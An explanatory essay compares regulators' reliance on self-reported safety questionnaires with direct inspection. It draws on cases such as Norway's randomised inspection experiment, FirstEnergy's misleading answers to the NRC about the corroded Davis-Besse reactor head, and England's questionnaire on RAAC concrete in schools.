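# Self-reported questionnaires and direct inspection in safety regulation

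## What a safety questionnaire tells a regulator

A safety questionnaire is a set of written questions that an organisation answers about the safety of its own plant, building, service or system. It may be voluntary or compulsory. Regulators send out questionnaires when they have more sites to oversee than inspectors can visit, and they have relied on the answers in nuclear power, school buildings, hospitals, chemical sites and defence contracting. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now answer similar questions about their models. The answers cost little to collect and arrive quickly, but the people who write them usually stand to lose if the answers reveal safety problems.

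### Terms

The *operator* is the organisation that runs the plant, building, service or system. In a *direct inspection*, someone who does not answer to the operator examines the thing itself or its original records. Inspections by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) range from a walk-through of less than half a day to weeks of collecting samples, according to EPA's *Monitoring Compliance*. EPA staff also carry out record reviews, reading documents at their own offices. If the operator wrote those documents for the agency, a record review can find gaps and contradictions in them, but nobody has yet looked at the site.

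A *third-party audit* is an examination by a body that is neither the operator nor the regulator. The US federal regulator inspects offshore oil platforms every year and requires a third-party audit of each operator's safety management system every three years (Webb, 2026, *Regulators rely on fossil fuel industry data. How often is it wrong?*).

An *attestation* is a formal statement of compliance for which the law can hold the signer responsible. Colorado puts one at the end of its yearly checklist for small producers of hazardous waste. The signer certifies that they have personally examined the information and that it is true "to the best of my knowledge", and acknowledges that wilfully false answers can bring fines and imprisonment. *Colorado’s ERP Program* (Schieffelin, 2012) reproduces the wording. The attestation binds the signer to be honest but does not guarantee that the waste drums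 are sound. Some questionnaires also ask for *self-assessed confidence*, which is how sure respondents say they are that an answer is right.

### Why regulators ask instead of look

Colorado had about 650 of these small producers and inspected about 90 of them a year. The inspections took two full-time staff and did not measurably raise compliance, and reaching every producer would have taken seven years. In 2007, Norway's environmental agency set out to check some 2,000 importers of goods likely to contain hazardous substances, but it had resources for only about 50 visits a year, so a full round would have taken 40 years. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) describes how the agency covered another 100 to 200 firms a year by having them fill in the inspection form themselves. A written form is also fast. Colorado sends its checklist to every facility each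 year and can set a deadline as short as 14 days.

American oil and gas regulators rely heavily on self-reporting. Operators report their own emissions, spill volumes and well-pressure tests, and agencies review the figures and inspect some of the sites. E&E News, POLITICO's energy news service, polled 21 state agencies and five federal ones about their inspections and false data; 12 state and three federal agencies replied. Texas, the largest producer, has 131 field inspectors, and New Mexico, the second largest, has 18. Michigan has 30, although New Mexico pumped 238 times as much crude as Michigan in September 2025. Most of the state regulators in the poll said they make operators attest that their filings are accurate.

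The replies on falsified data are harder to interpret. Texas counted 81 cases that it had referred for enforcement since 2020, Utah and Virginia said they had never encountered one, and Oklahoma and Louisiana had kept no count. States that report no cases may have honest operators or may do few checks. Dwayne Purvis, an energy adviser whom Webb interviewed, thinks most operators are accurate on most forms. Adam Peltz of the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, says the states are too overwhelmed to audit the data systematically. The two views are compatible. As early as 1993, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted that EPA considered self-reporting the cornerstone of its system but lacked adequate controls to detect error or fraud in the sampling data. EPA used the same word, "cornerstone", in its 2026 statement to E&E News.

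Even with more inspectors, regulators would need to question operators, because operators know things that a visitor cannot see. According to the National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program for Increased Agility* (2021), some offshore inspections last only a few hours, and inspectors can test only a small subset of what might be wrong. If the operator knew the date in advance, the site may also look safer than it usually is. An inspector cannot find a near miss inside a chemical plant unless somebody recorded it. Yet self-reporting seems weakest for such events. Etienne (2010), in *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers*, examined the 135 events at chemical firms that entered the French national database in 2006 and judged that 108 had very likely been visible from outside, through signs such as fires, explosions, dead fish or a call to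 the fire brigade. Safety researchers generally hold that near misses far outnumber accidents, so the missing reports probably concern events that only the operator could have disclosed.

### Three uses of the answers

How much a wrong answer matters depends on what the regulator does with it. It does the least harm when the regulator uses the questionnaire to choose where to inspect, because the result is a wasted or delayed visit. Massachusetts asks dry cleaners, printers and photo processors to certify their own compliance each year, then sends inspectors both to a random set of firms and to firms whose forms look suspicious. EPA's *ERP States Produce Results* (2007) reports that 63% of the targeted visits led to enforcement, against 42% of the random ones. The analysis was preliminary, but one would expect targeted visits to lead to enforcement more often. A wrong answer can do more harm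 if the regulator gives up the random visits, because a firm that lies consistently will never look suspicious.

Other regulators accept the answers in place of an inspection, and Norway's environmental agency tested that substitution in a planned experiment, which Telle helped to set up. The agency had too few staff and knew little about the importers, so it grouped similar firms and randomly assigned those in each group either to a visit, where an official filled in a form on site, or to filling in the same form themselves and posting it back. Officials then evaluated all the forms in the same way. Among 114 visits and 420 posted forms between 2008 and 2010, they found at least one violation at 54% of the visited firms and 30% of those that reported on themselves. Because assignment was random, the true rates should have been about equal, and the gap of 24 percentage points comes from who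 filled in the form. The experiment covers one set of rules in one country, and officials did not record how serious the violations were.

An EPA comparison of dry cleaners is more favourable to questionnaires. Michigan inspected every shop every year, while Massachusetts used its questionnaire-based certification scheme. Both states averaged 82% compliance on six comparable pollution-control practices, and Massachusetts needed about half the staff. However, the Massachusetts average comes from 25 randomly chosen shops, and the state kept inspectors in the field throughout. The result therefore supports questionnaires backed by inspections, but it provides little evidence about questionnaires used alone.

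The remaining use of self-reported data is as evidence for a regulator's decision. In Colorado, oil and gas operators submit laboratory results when they ask the state to declare a polluted well site clean. In 2024 operators told the state that outside consultants had falsified some of these results. Investigators have so far found more than 3,200 faked data points at 404 locations, and Webb reports that the state had closed multiple sites that would not have qualified without the false data. The Colorado Sun (2024) reports the regulator's early view that the false data posed no new or increased risk, though some spills might affect the environment for longer. Even so, the state had already acted on the data and must now reopen files it had closed.

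### Four ways an answer can mislead

A respondent may not know that its answers are false. Chevron, one of the Colorado operators, says its consultant hid the fraud from the company as well as from the state. If that is true, Chevron passed on false figures in good faith. Neither an attestation nor self-assessed confidence protects against this, because a company that trusts its laboratory reports will say it is sure.

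A respondent may know the facts but misjudge them. Etienne studied a French chemical plant that inspectors regarded as open and well run. An agitator in a process vessel failed twice, once after a power cut and once because of a software fault, and both times the reaction ran out of control. Safety equipment caught nearly all the escaping material. Several people at the plant took this as proof that the safeguards worked, but the events had also exposed a design flaw that could have caused a large release of toxic gas if other safeguards had failed too. The plant reported neither event to the inspectorate.

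A regulator may ask the wrong question. An operator can truthfully answer that every safety valve is in place even though its night crew has never been trained to handle a stuck one. The National Academies committee worried that operators focus on what inspectors can easily see and underinvest in training and working procedures; a checklist about equipment encourages the same neglect. Poor wording also leads to wrong answers. Florida asked car repair shops a yes-or-no question about whether they met "all requirements" for used antifreeze, a phrase that covered receipts, quantities, dates and in some cases laboratory tests. EPA advises agencies to suspect their own communication when many respondents get the same item wrong.

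Respondents may also conceal faults. Aghorn Energy, a Texas producer, admitted to federal regulators that it had falsified well-integrity tests and pressure charts filed with the state. Concealment is usually less blatant and can be hard to tell from misjudgement. The safety manager at the French plant defended its silence by saying that everything had stayed contained, and that an inspector had halted production at a sister plant after a report, although that halt came after the silence it was supposed to explain. Etienne could not establish how much each motive mattered. People also admit violations more readily than might be expected when they see a way back into compliance. When Rhode Island offered car body shops a chance to correct faults without fear of enforcement, a fifth of all the shops in the state volunteered that they were breaking the rules. Whether an operator discloses a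 fault will depend more on what it expects to lose by hiding it, and how likely it thinks a check is, than on the wording of the form.

All four look the same to a regulator, who sees only a tick in the box marked "yes". The Norwegian experiment shows how hard it is to tell them apart. Telle's 2012 summary used the term "evasive reporting", with a footnote acknowledging that the firms might simply have been ignorant of the rules, perhaps by choice. The journal version, Telle (2013), used the more neutral "under-reporting". Whether a firm lied or misunderstood matters in practice because clearer guidance only helps with misunderstanding.

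### A worked example

In this invented example, a regulator oversees 10,000 buildings, of which 200 (2%) have a dangerous fault. Every operator returns a questionnaire. The operators of 140 faulty buildings (70%) report a possible problem. The operators of the other 60 report none, and their answers are *false negatives*. Among the 9,800 sound buildings, 3% of operators report a possible problem, which gives 294 *false positives*.

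| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible problem reported | 140 | 294 | 434 |
| Reported clear | 60 | 9,506 | 9,566 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

This questionnaire is an excellent guide to where to inspect. Visiting the 434 buildings with a reported problem finds 140 faults, about one in three, while visiting 434 at random would find about nine. It is more doubtful as a substitute for inspection. Of the 9,566 buildings reported clear, 60 are faulty, which is about 0.6% of the "clear" answers but 30% of all the dangerous buildings. Whether a 0.6% error rate is tolerable depends on what happens when a faulty building fails.

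The regulator, however, does not know that the questionnaire catches 70% of faults. It has only 434 answers that indicate a fault and 9,566 that do not. Suppose it inspects the 434 buildings and confirms 140 faults. That result is equally consistent with a questionnaire that missed 60 faults (and caught 70%), missed 10 (and caught 93%) or missed 260 (and caught 35%). The regulator cannot tell which is true because any missed faults are in the buildings it has not inspected.

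To find out how many faulty buildings a questionnaire missed, someone has to inspect buildings whose operators reported no problem. A *verification sample* is a set of answers, ideally chosen at random, that the regulator checks by inspection. In a sample of 500 buildings reported as clear, the regulator should expect to find about three faulty ones if the questionnaire missed 60, about fourteen if it missed 260, and probably none if it missed ten. Three in 500 scales up to about 57 in all 9,566 buildings reported as clear. Adding the 140 faulty buildings the questionnaire caught gives 197, so the estimated share caught is 71%, close to the true 70%. Such small counts vary a good deal by chance, so the number of answers to check depends on how rare the fault is and how much error the regulator can accept.

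The rate at which operators and inspectors agree is a poor measure of how well a questionnaire reveals faults, because most items on most forms are in order and both sides report them that way. In Colorado in 2008, facility and inspector both answered yes on 997 checklist items. Inspectors marked 85 items as failing, and the facilities had reported only one of them, yet overall agreement was above 90%. One in 85 understates how many faults the facilities reported, because the state gave no count of those reported and then fixed before the visit. The same caution about agreement rates applies to the figure of up to 86% that EPA cites from Massachusetts. Florida counted shops instead of items. Inspectors there found that 74% of the sampled repair shops had breached at least one requirement they had reported meeting, though none of these breaches was of the most serious kind.

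Instead of visiting, a regulator can sometimes check an operator's reports against a record the operator does not control. American nursing homes must report residents' serious falls, and the government uses those reports to publish fall rates. The inspector general of the US health department compared the reports with hospital claims to Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that covers most residents. The claims showed 42,864 falls with major injury and a hospital stay in the year to June 2023, and the homes had failed to report 43% of them (HHS OIG, 2026). The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported the falls, so anyone who used those rates to decide which homes could go without a visit would have skipped the homes that were worst at reporting.

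## Davis-Besse: a nuclear operator's written answers and a corroded reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear plants, had no outside record like Medicare's to check the answers it received from FirstEnergy, the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio. FirstEnergy held the videotapes and internal reports that could have corrected those answers. In the autumn of 2001 the NRC had to decide how long Davis-Besse could run before someone examined its reactor for cracks. FirstEnergy argued in sworn written answers that the examination could wait, and the NRC agreed to a delay of nearly seven weeks. In March 2002 workers cleaned the top of the reactor and found that acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel. GAO, in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), called it the most serious safety issue to confront the American commercial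 nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

### How a cracked nozzle corrodes a reactor

Davis-Besse is a pressurized water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. The operator dissolves boric acid in the water to help control the nuclear reaction. A domed steel lid called the vessel head closes the top of the reactor. The head was 6.63 inches thick, with a thin stainless steel liner on the inside to resist corrosion. Sixty-nine metal tubes called nozzles, each about four inches across, pass through the head, and most hold the drives for the control rods that shut the reactor down.

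The NRC (2002) explained the corrosion in its inspection team's report. The nozzle alloy can crack in hot water if welding has left stress in the metal. Once a crack goes all the way through, coolant seeps into the narrow gap between the nozzle and the head and climbs to the outer surface, where the water turns to steam and leaves white crystals of boric acid. Dry crystals do little harm to hot steel, but a concentrated wet solution can be highly corrosive. In November 2001, the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, documented a test in which steel corroded at up to 2.37 inches a year.

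These leaks are tiny. One of a thousandth of a gallon a minute is well below what the plant's leak detectors can pick up, but it leaves about 15 pounds of crystals in a year. The most sensitive way to find a leak is to clean off old deposits, which could hide new ones, and then look at the outside of the head. This was hard at Davis-Besse because an enclosure surrounded the head. Staff had to look in through 18 openings, each five inches by seven, with a small camera on a pole, and could barely reach the centre of the dome. Flanges, the bolted joints above the head, had also leaked for years and dripped boric acid onto it, so staff could attribute any deposit to a harmless cause. But flange leaks normally leave white or pale crystals, and red or rust-coloured ones were listed in the plant's procedure as a sign of corrosion.

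The direction of some newly found cracks alarmed the NRC in 2001. A crack along a nozzle causes a leak, but a crack around it can grow until the nozzle breaks and the pressure throws it out, leaving a hole in the reactor. Early that year Duke Energy found cracks running 165 degrees around two nozzles at its Oconee 3 reactor. The only outward sign had been small deposits of boric acid at nine nozzles, on a reactor head that Duke had cleaned during the previous shutdown.

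### What the NRC asked

On 3 August 2001 the NRC (2001) announced that it was sending a questionnaire, Bulletin 2001-01, to the operators of 69 pressurized water reactors. Operators had 30 days to reply in writing, under oath, and the NRC estimated that each response would take 140 hours of work.

The industry had already built a model that ranked plants by how long and at what temperature their reactor heads had run. It calculated how many more years at full power each plant would need to reach the condition Oconee 3 was in when Duke found the cracks. In the bulletin, the NRC (2001) grouped the plants by this number and suggested how thoroughly each group should inspect.

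| Plant's position | Inspection the NRC staff suggested |
|---|---|
| Cracked or leaking nozzles already found | Examination through the full thickness of every nozzle, for example by ultrasound |
| Less than 5 years from Oconee 3's condition | Visual examination of every nozzle, with proof that a leak at that plant would show |
| 5 to 30 years | Visual examination of every nozzle, good enough to pick out small deposits |
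| More than 30 years | Nothing beyond existing requirements |

The NRC acknowledged that the model had large uncertainties and could not predict cracking. An earlier industry model had put one Arkansas reactor more than 15 years behind the most susceptible plant, but the Arkansas reactor's nozzles had cracked anyway. A rough ranking is still good enough for deciding which plants should inspect first. The NRC wanted plants in the under-five-years group to inspect by 31 December 2001, and an operator that planned to wait longer had to explain in its answer why its plant would meet the regulations in the meantime. Until such a plant was inspected, the written answer would take the place of an inspection.

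The NRC clearly asked each operator to describe its inspections of the reactor vessel head over the past four years, what they had found, and anything that obstructed their view of the bare metal. It also warned that old boric acid could hide a new leak. On 20 September, in *Circumferential Cracking of Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Penetration Nozzles* (2001), the NRC instructed its inspectors to support the review of what operators were doing in response.

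### What FirstEnergy answered

FirstEnergy replied on 4 September and added to its answer on 17 and 30 October. Two August drafts, later exhibits in an NRC enforcement case, show how staff wrote the account of past inspections. In *Serial 2731 8-23-01 Prasoon's comments and resolution*, Cook (2001) sent colleagues a draft with comments from an engineer, Prasoon Goyal. In *Serial 2731*, Cook (2001) circulated a version the same morning that incorporated most of those comments. Nobody had yet signed the oath page, and the wording could still change before the final letter, but the drafts can be compared with the plant records that the NRC's team examined in 2002.

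FirstEnergy openly stated in the drafts that Davis-Besse was 3.1 years from Oconee 3's condition, in the group of plants that the NRC considered highly susceptible. It was much less open about access to the bare metal. It wrote that the insulation sat about two inches above the head and would not impede an inspection, and it mentioned the small openings as the route for the camera without calling them a limitation.

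FirstEnergy's staff had been calling the access openings an impediment for years. In 1994 an engineer asked for larger ones because workers could scrub only the lower third of the reactor head and the camera did not cover all of it. In 1996, five years before the NRC asked about impediments, another internal report recorded that poor access kept staff from following the corrosion procedure in full, and that the remaining deposits made it difficult to tell a leaking flange from a cracked nozzle. Managers approved the larger openings in 1994 and funded them in 1998, but NRC (2002) told Congress that they then postponed the work until the 2004 shutdown, partly for budget reasons.

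The drafts described an uneven layer of boric acid in April 1998, with lumps ranging from brown to white, blamed leaking flanges, and reported that staff had cleaned the head. The plant's records show that staff removed the deposits "as best as we can" and left the rest. The deposits had grown before both the 1996 and 1998 inspections, although no flanges had leaked in 1996 and only one was leaking in 1998. The NRC team concluded that the acid must have been coming from somewhere else, and that staff had apparently not inferred this.

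FirstEnergy's account of April 2000 differs most from the records. In its drafts, the company described "some accumulation" of boric acid, reported no visible evidence of nozzle leakage, said it had inspected about 90% of the nozzles, and cited a later video of the clean head. Staff at the time had recorded red-brown, lava-like deposits more than an inch thick over much of the head, so hard that they needed crowbars to remove them. The NRC's team watched the video made after the cleaning and saw a thick layer still surrounding the nozzles in the centre.

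According to the drafts, staff had examined the head at every refuelling, although nobody could find a record of an examination in 1994, and Davis-Besse had "not previously identified" leaking or cracked nozzles. The second claim was literally accurate because staff had never traced a deposit to a nozzle, but they were unlikely to identify leaks in nozzles they could not see. The plant's licence conditions prohibited running with *known* leakage from the reactor's pressure boundary, so FirstEnergy also had something to gain from not knowing about leaks.

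Goyal's comments led to some corrections. He objected to labeling the 1998 examination with a formal inspection category because he had not performed that kind of inspection, and the revised draft omitted the label. He also proposed promising to use other methods on any nozzle that staff could not fully see, but Cook left that sentence out, citing an earlier e-mail. A similar promise elsewhere in the commented draft is also missing from Cook's revision. Whatever the reason for these omissions, either promise would have prompted the NRC to ask which nozzles staff could not fully see.

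By 17 October FirstEnergy had told the NRC part of this. According to the inspection team, the company disclosed in its September and October answers that boric acid had hidden four nozzles in the centre of the head since 1996. That count is hard to reconcile with the company's conclusion in 1996 that it had examined only 50% to 60% of the head, because the 69 nozzles stand about a foot apart across the whole dome. When staff looked again in February 2002, deposits several inches thick kept the camera from reaching 12 nozzles.

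In its answer of 30 October, FirstEnergy argued that it would not expect to see boric acid around those four nozzles even if they were cracked, because they fitted too tightly for coolant to escape. The NRC's team later called this unrealistic because the calculated tightness was at most a few hundred-thousandths of an inch, and the manufacturing tolerances were more than ten times larger. Even if FirstEnergy was right, no visual inspection, past or future, could show that these nozzles were sound, because a leak would leave no trace on the surface.

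### The decision to wait

FirstEnergy at first planned to run the reactor until its scheduled refuelling on 31 March 2002. Papers that the NRC later released, listed in NRC's *FOIA/PA-2002-0229* (2002), show that NRC staff were working on a shutdown order by the start of November and met FirstEnergy at least four times that month to discuss crack growth, risk and inspection plans. On 5 November a staff member sent an e-mail about the cost of a shutdown, and several e-mails over the next three days were about reviewing FirstEnergy's videotapes of past inspections. The tapes were original records, so a full viewing by NRC staff would have counted as a direct inspection. The team that watched them in 2002 saw rust-brown deposits already stuck firmly to the head in the 1998 tape.

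On 21 November the staff sent the draft order to the Commission, the presidentially appointed body that heads the NRC, but the NRC did not issue it. On 29 November the director of the reactor office concluded that Davis-Besse could run safely until 16 February, provided FirstEnergy took extra precautions such as assigning an additional operator to the control room. Nuclear Engineering International reported that FirstEnergy brought its shutdown forward by six weeks and promised a visual and non-destructive examination of all the nozzles.

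### What workers found

The plant shut down on 16 February 2002, and staff examined all 69 nozzles by ultrasound and found cracks in five. The cracks went all the way through the wall in nozzles 1, 2 and 3, which were three of the four nozzles that FirstEnergy had said it could not view. Nozzle 2 also had a crack that ran partway around it and about halfway through the wall.

On 5 March workers were repairing nozzle 3 when their cutting machine unexpectedly turned 15 degrees. They withdrew it and found that the nozzle had tipped against its neighbour because too little steel remained to hold it upright. After washing off the boric acid with hot water, they saw a cavity five to seven inches long and four to five inches wide. Acid had corroded through the full thickness of the structural steel and left only the liner, which was between 0.24 and 0.38 inches thick. The liner was not designed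 to hold the pressure of the coolant, and it had bulged outward by about an eighth of an inch.

If it had burst, coolant would have poured into the containment building. The NRC calculated that the emergency cooling systems could have coped with a break 20 times the size of the damaged area, and that radiation at the site boundary would have stayed far below the legal limit. Those calculations assume the emergency systems would have worked as designed. If they did, a disaster was less likely than photographs of the cavity suggest, but the NRC still judged that the corrosion had unacceptably reduced the safety margin of one of the plant's three main barriers against a release of radioactive material.

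The team concluded that the steel had been corroding for at least four years. The NRC's preliminary notice, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, dated evidence of corrosion to "at least as early as 1998". Some of that evidence was away from the head. In 1999 the filters on the plant's radiation monitors, which staff normally changed monthly, began to clog with yellowish-brown material, sometimes within a day or two. An outside laboratory identified iron oxide, which it thought probably came from a very small steam leak. Staff also kept having to clean boric acid off the air coolers, and by the summer of 1999 the acid had turned rust-coloured. FirstEnergy later acknowledged that staff had noticed all these problems without recognising what they meant together.

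Nothing in the inspection report or the drafts suggests that anyone knew about the cavity in the autumn of 2001. For years, staff had misjudged what the deposits meant. But FirstEnergy hid how poor its inspections had been, which the NRC needed to know to decide how much weight to give "no visible evidence" of a leak.

The NRC's own task force on the lessons of the case thought that with accurate answers the agency might have found the leaks and the corrosion "a few months sooner" (quoted in a reply to GAO, NRC 2004). That seems about right, since the steel had been corroding long before the NRC sent out its bulletin. During those extra months, however, the reactor ran with only the liner, or very little more, holding back its coolant at one spot.

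### Penalties and blame

FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary paid a civil penalty of $5.45 million in 2005. In January 2006 it agreed to pay a further $28 million in penalties, restitution and community service projects in exchange for deferred prosecution, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). Each sum was a record for the American nuclear industry at the time, and the company could not legally pass either on to its customers, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006).

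In the agreement, the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC. Good Jobs First, which keeps a database of corporate penalties, says these were meant to persuade the NRC that the plant was safe to operate beyond 31 December 2001. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* reported that a grand jury also indicted two former employees, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, and a former contractor for false statements. The contractor was Rodney Cook, who had circulated the August drafts. Juries convicted Geisen in 2007 and Siemaszko in 2008, but acquitted Cook.

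Hubert Bell, the NRC's inspector general, criticized the agency's own conduct in a report issued on 30 December 2002. Nine days later, in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied for a unanimous Commission that most of Bell's report was "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

Bell had concluded that the NRC allowed the delay in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Meserve answered that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that the extra weeks raised no significant safety concern, and that the NRC considers costs only after it is satisfied on safety. Bell also found that the December deadline had no scientific basis, which left staff struggling to explain why 31 December was safer than 1 January. Meserve reasonably replied that the bulletin had always let an operator propose a later date if it could justify one.

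They disagreed most sharply over the burden of proof. Bell thought the NRC had informally come to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant down. He reported that the director of the reactor office had never intended to issue the draft order because he believed he lacked a regulatory basis for it. Meserve responded that no senior colleague remembered the director raising such doubts, and that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had failed to make its case. But he accepted that staff should have documented their reasoning sooner; they published the details in December 2002, a year after the decision.

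Meserve's defence is weakest where it relies on hindsight. He argued that the February inspection had vindicated the staff, because the cracks were of the sizes and types they had predicted. In the same memorandum, he called it unfair to judge the decision by the corrosion, which the staff had not known about until the same shutdown revealed it. If later discoveries count, the corrosion does too; otherwise the decision has to be judged on the information the NRC had in November, including FirstEnergy's account of its own inspections. Meserve pointed out that Bell had not challenged the staff's assessment of the information FirstEnergy supplied. Three years later, the company admitted that its employees had given the NRC false information.

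The NRC had also missed a chance to find the problem itself. During the 2000 shutdown, someone showed its resident inspector at the plant a photograph of rust and boric acid on the head, which GAO (2004) reproduces, but the agency did not follow up. An NRC memorandum later described the agency's handling of that shutdown as an institutional failure, according to *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004).

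### From a second questionnaire to an order

The first bulletin did prompt operators to inspect their reactors. By early 2002, Nuclear Engineering International reported, 13 reactors had cracks or were highly susceptible to them. Operators had found and repaired cracks at four, found none at seven, and had yet to inspect two, one of them Davis-Besse. Three of the four cracked reactors were at Oconee, where the problem had first come to light, so the only new discovery by then was at Crystal River 3 in Florida. Operators later found three cracked nozzles at a plant that the model had placed 14.3 years from Oconee 3's condition. The inspection that FirstEnergy carried out because of the bulletin led its workers to the cavity. These discoveries all came from examinations that the NRC had pressed operators to make, and the operators' descriptions of past inspections were much less useful, at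 least at Davis-Besse.

The NRC's first response to the cavity was another questionnaire. In Bulletin 2002-01, issued on 18 March 2002, the NRC (2002) gave operators 15 days to report any deposits or damage that could have led to corrosion, and to assess whether their inspection programmes could detect thinning of the head. They also had to state whether they had reasonable assurance of meeting the regulations and, if not, describe their plans for shutting down. The NRC required operators to provide this information, whereas in the first bulletin it had requested most of the information it wanted and required only a reply saying whether the operator would provide it.

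Nuclear Engineering International reported that, judging by the replies, no other plant appeared to be heading for damage like that at Davis-Besse, and that some operators had volunteered to inspect the bare metal even at reactors with a low ranking. But the NRC had warned in the bulletin that some earlier inspections might not have been able to find a cavity next to the liner. The smaller cavity beside nozzle 2 also suggested that corrosion could begin beneath the surface, where a camera would miss it. An operator could therefore honestly but wrongly report that a reactor head was free of corrosion.

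In February 2003 the NRC issued Order EA-03-009, which required operators to carry out inspections that the NRC specified. According to a copy of the text that Siegel (2003) circulated by e-mail that month, the NRC reasoned that the inspections then in use might miss small leaks from cracked nozzles, and that such leaks could corrode the head. The NRC also wrote that it had issued the first bulletin because the existing engineering code and regulations did not adequately cover these inspections. For the previous year and a half, it had tried to fill that gap by asking operators to explain and justify their own plans.

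## Weak concrete in English schools: asking people who could not see the fault

FirstEnergy could have corrected its answers to the NRC from its own records. Most of the bodies that run England's schools had nothing comparable when the Department for Education (DfE) sent them a questionnaire in March 2022 about reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC), a lightweight concrete that can collapse without warning. Building records were patchy, ceilings often covered the structure, and many schools had nobody on the staff who would recognise the material. Wrong answers probably came mostly from ignorance, since these bodies also had less reason than a reactor operator to hide a problem. DfE paid for a specialist to visit schools that reported suspected RAAC, although until May 2023 the operator might have to pay for repairs if RAAC was confirmed.

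England has 21,600 state schools with about 64,000 buildings, according to *Condition of school buildings* (2023) by the National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for Parliament. The operator of a school, which the Department for Education (DfE) calls its responsible body, must keep the buildings safe. The operator is usually the local council or an academy trust, an organisation that runs schools independently of the council. DfE distributes the funding and is accountable for the school system as a whole.

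### Why RAAC fails without warning

Builders used RAAC from the 1950s to the mid-1990s, mostly as ready-made panels in flat roofs and sometimes in floors and walls. The panels are typically 600 mm wide and up to six metres long, according to the Department for Education's *Reinforced Autoclaved Aerated Concrete (RAAC)* (2024), a guide for school staff. The concrete is full of bubbles and contains no stones, so it is light but considerably weaker than ordinary concrete. A screwdriver pressed into the surface leaves a dent. Amy Neeves, who manages an academy trust's buildings, explained in the education magazine Tes that moisture can also get in through the pores and rust the steel bars. She cited an estimate by the Standing Committee on Structural Safety, which collects engineers' safety concerns, that the panels had a useful life of around 30 years. By that estimate, even the newest panels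 would reach their limit in the mid-2020s.

A deteriorating panel may bow, crack or show damp. But it can also fail at its ends, where it rests on a wall or beam, and damage there is very difficult to see from underneath. Susan Acland-Hood, DfE's most senior official, told MPs this in the Education Committee's *Unsafe concrete in education settings* (2023). To be confident that the panels were sound, engineers would have to drill into the ends of a great many of them.

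Somebody checking a school roof therefore has to work out whether it contains RAAC and, if so, whether the RAAC is about to fail. Finding RAAC is fairly easy if the panels are exposed, because most have V-shaped grooves between them at regular intervals. A suspended ceiling or plaster hides the grooves, and staff cannot simply remove it because they might disturb asbestos. Judging the condition of RAAC is hard even for professionals. Baroness Barran, then the minister for the school system, told the same hearing that surveyors had been good at identifying RAAC but much less good at grading its condition.

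### From a collapsed roof to a questionnaire

In July 2018 the roof of Singlewell Primary School in Kent suddenly collapsed, according to the Education Committee's *Foundations of Learning* (2026). DfE heard about it in October and warned all operators in December. The Standing Committee had already recommended in 1999 that owners of schools and other buildings with pre-1980 RAAC roofs have them inspected. DfE published a guide to identifying RAAC in February 2021. That July it reviewed the information it held, concluded that this could not show how widespread RAAC was, and decided that it needed a questionnaire, which operators received more than three and a half years after the collapse.

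DfE had building surveys of almost every school from between 2017 and 2019, but the surveyors had looked only at what was visible. DfE believes they misidentified some types of construction because some surveyors lacked specialist training and modern cladding concealed some older buildings. DfE added RAAC to its next round of surveys, but that round runs from 2021 to 2026, whereas a questionnaire could reach every operator at once.

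In 2021 DfE had already asked all of the roughly 3,000 operators for details of buildings with serious structural problems. By May 2023 it had 191 replies. It was hard to tell whether the other operators had sound buildings or had problems they had not reported. The National Audit Office reported that DfE's biggest concern was that some operators did not know they had a problem, because structural weaknesses are often hidden.

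### What DfE asked, and who answered

Official descriptions of the RAAC questionnaire differ. In *Schools*, a written answer to Parliament, Gullis (2022) said it asked whether RAAC was present and how operators were managing it. In one passage, the NAO said it asked whether operators had done work to identify RAAC. An operator could answer that question truthfully without revealing whether it had found any. Neeves noted that DfE did not yet expect operators to have inspected their buildings, and asked for their plans and timescales.

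Barran gave the fullest explanation in September 2023, when she told the Education Committee that DfE had designed the questionnaire to learn whether it should worry about operators' capacity to deal with RAAC. Many of the questions were less clear than "Do you or don't you think you've got it?" Eighteen months after designing it, DfE was relying on the answers to find schools with dangerous roofs. Its staff had to work through the replies to find out which operators were unsure, and Barran could not tell the committee how many had answered that they did not know.

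One MP doubted that head teachers knew enough about their buildings to answer. Jane Cunliffe, DfE's chief operating officer, replied that the job fell to the operator and that DfE's guidance recommended an estates manager, the person who looks after the buildings. Dickens reports in *DfE to check accuracy of schools' RAAC surveys* that anyone unsure could get help from a building surveyor or contact DfE.

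Neeves advised schools without an experienced person to pay for a professional. But Rob Read, who led DfE's work on building safety, said at an education trade show in 2023 that schools could have avoided costly outside surveys by checking records, asking staff or just looking at the structure. "There's not a very high bar for that," he added, as reported by Booth in *Avoid costly survey on 'crumbly concrete', DfE tells schools*. This was reasonable advice for a school with exposed panels or good drawings, but where a ceiling covered the roof, a school that took a quick look could easily answer "no" without good grounds. Records were not always passed on, either. Barran had heard of a school that changed operator after a building survey for RAAC, and nobody had given the new operator the results.

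### The answers by May 2023

DfE was by then concentrating on about 14,900 schools with buildings from between 1930 and 1990. It started the range two decades before RAAC came into use because people can get a building's age wrong. Operators had replied for 86% of these schools, but only 6,300 schools (42%) had reported finishing the work to identify RAAC. Of the 8,600 unresolved schools, about 2,100 had sent no reply, so the remaining 6,500 or so must have replied without finishing the work, or without being aware of the risks.

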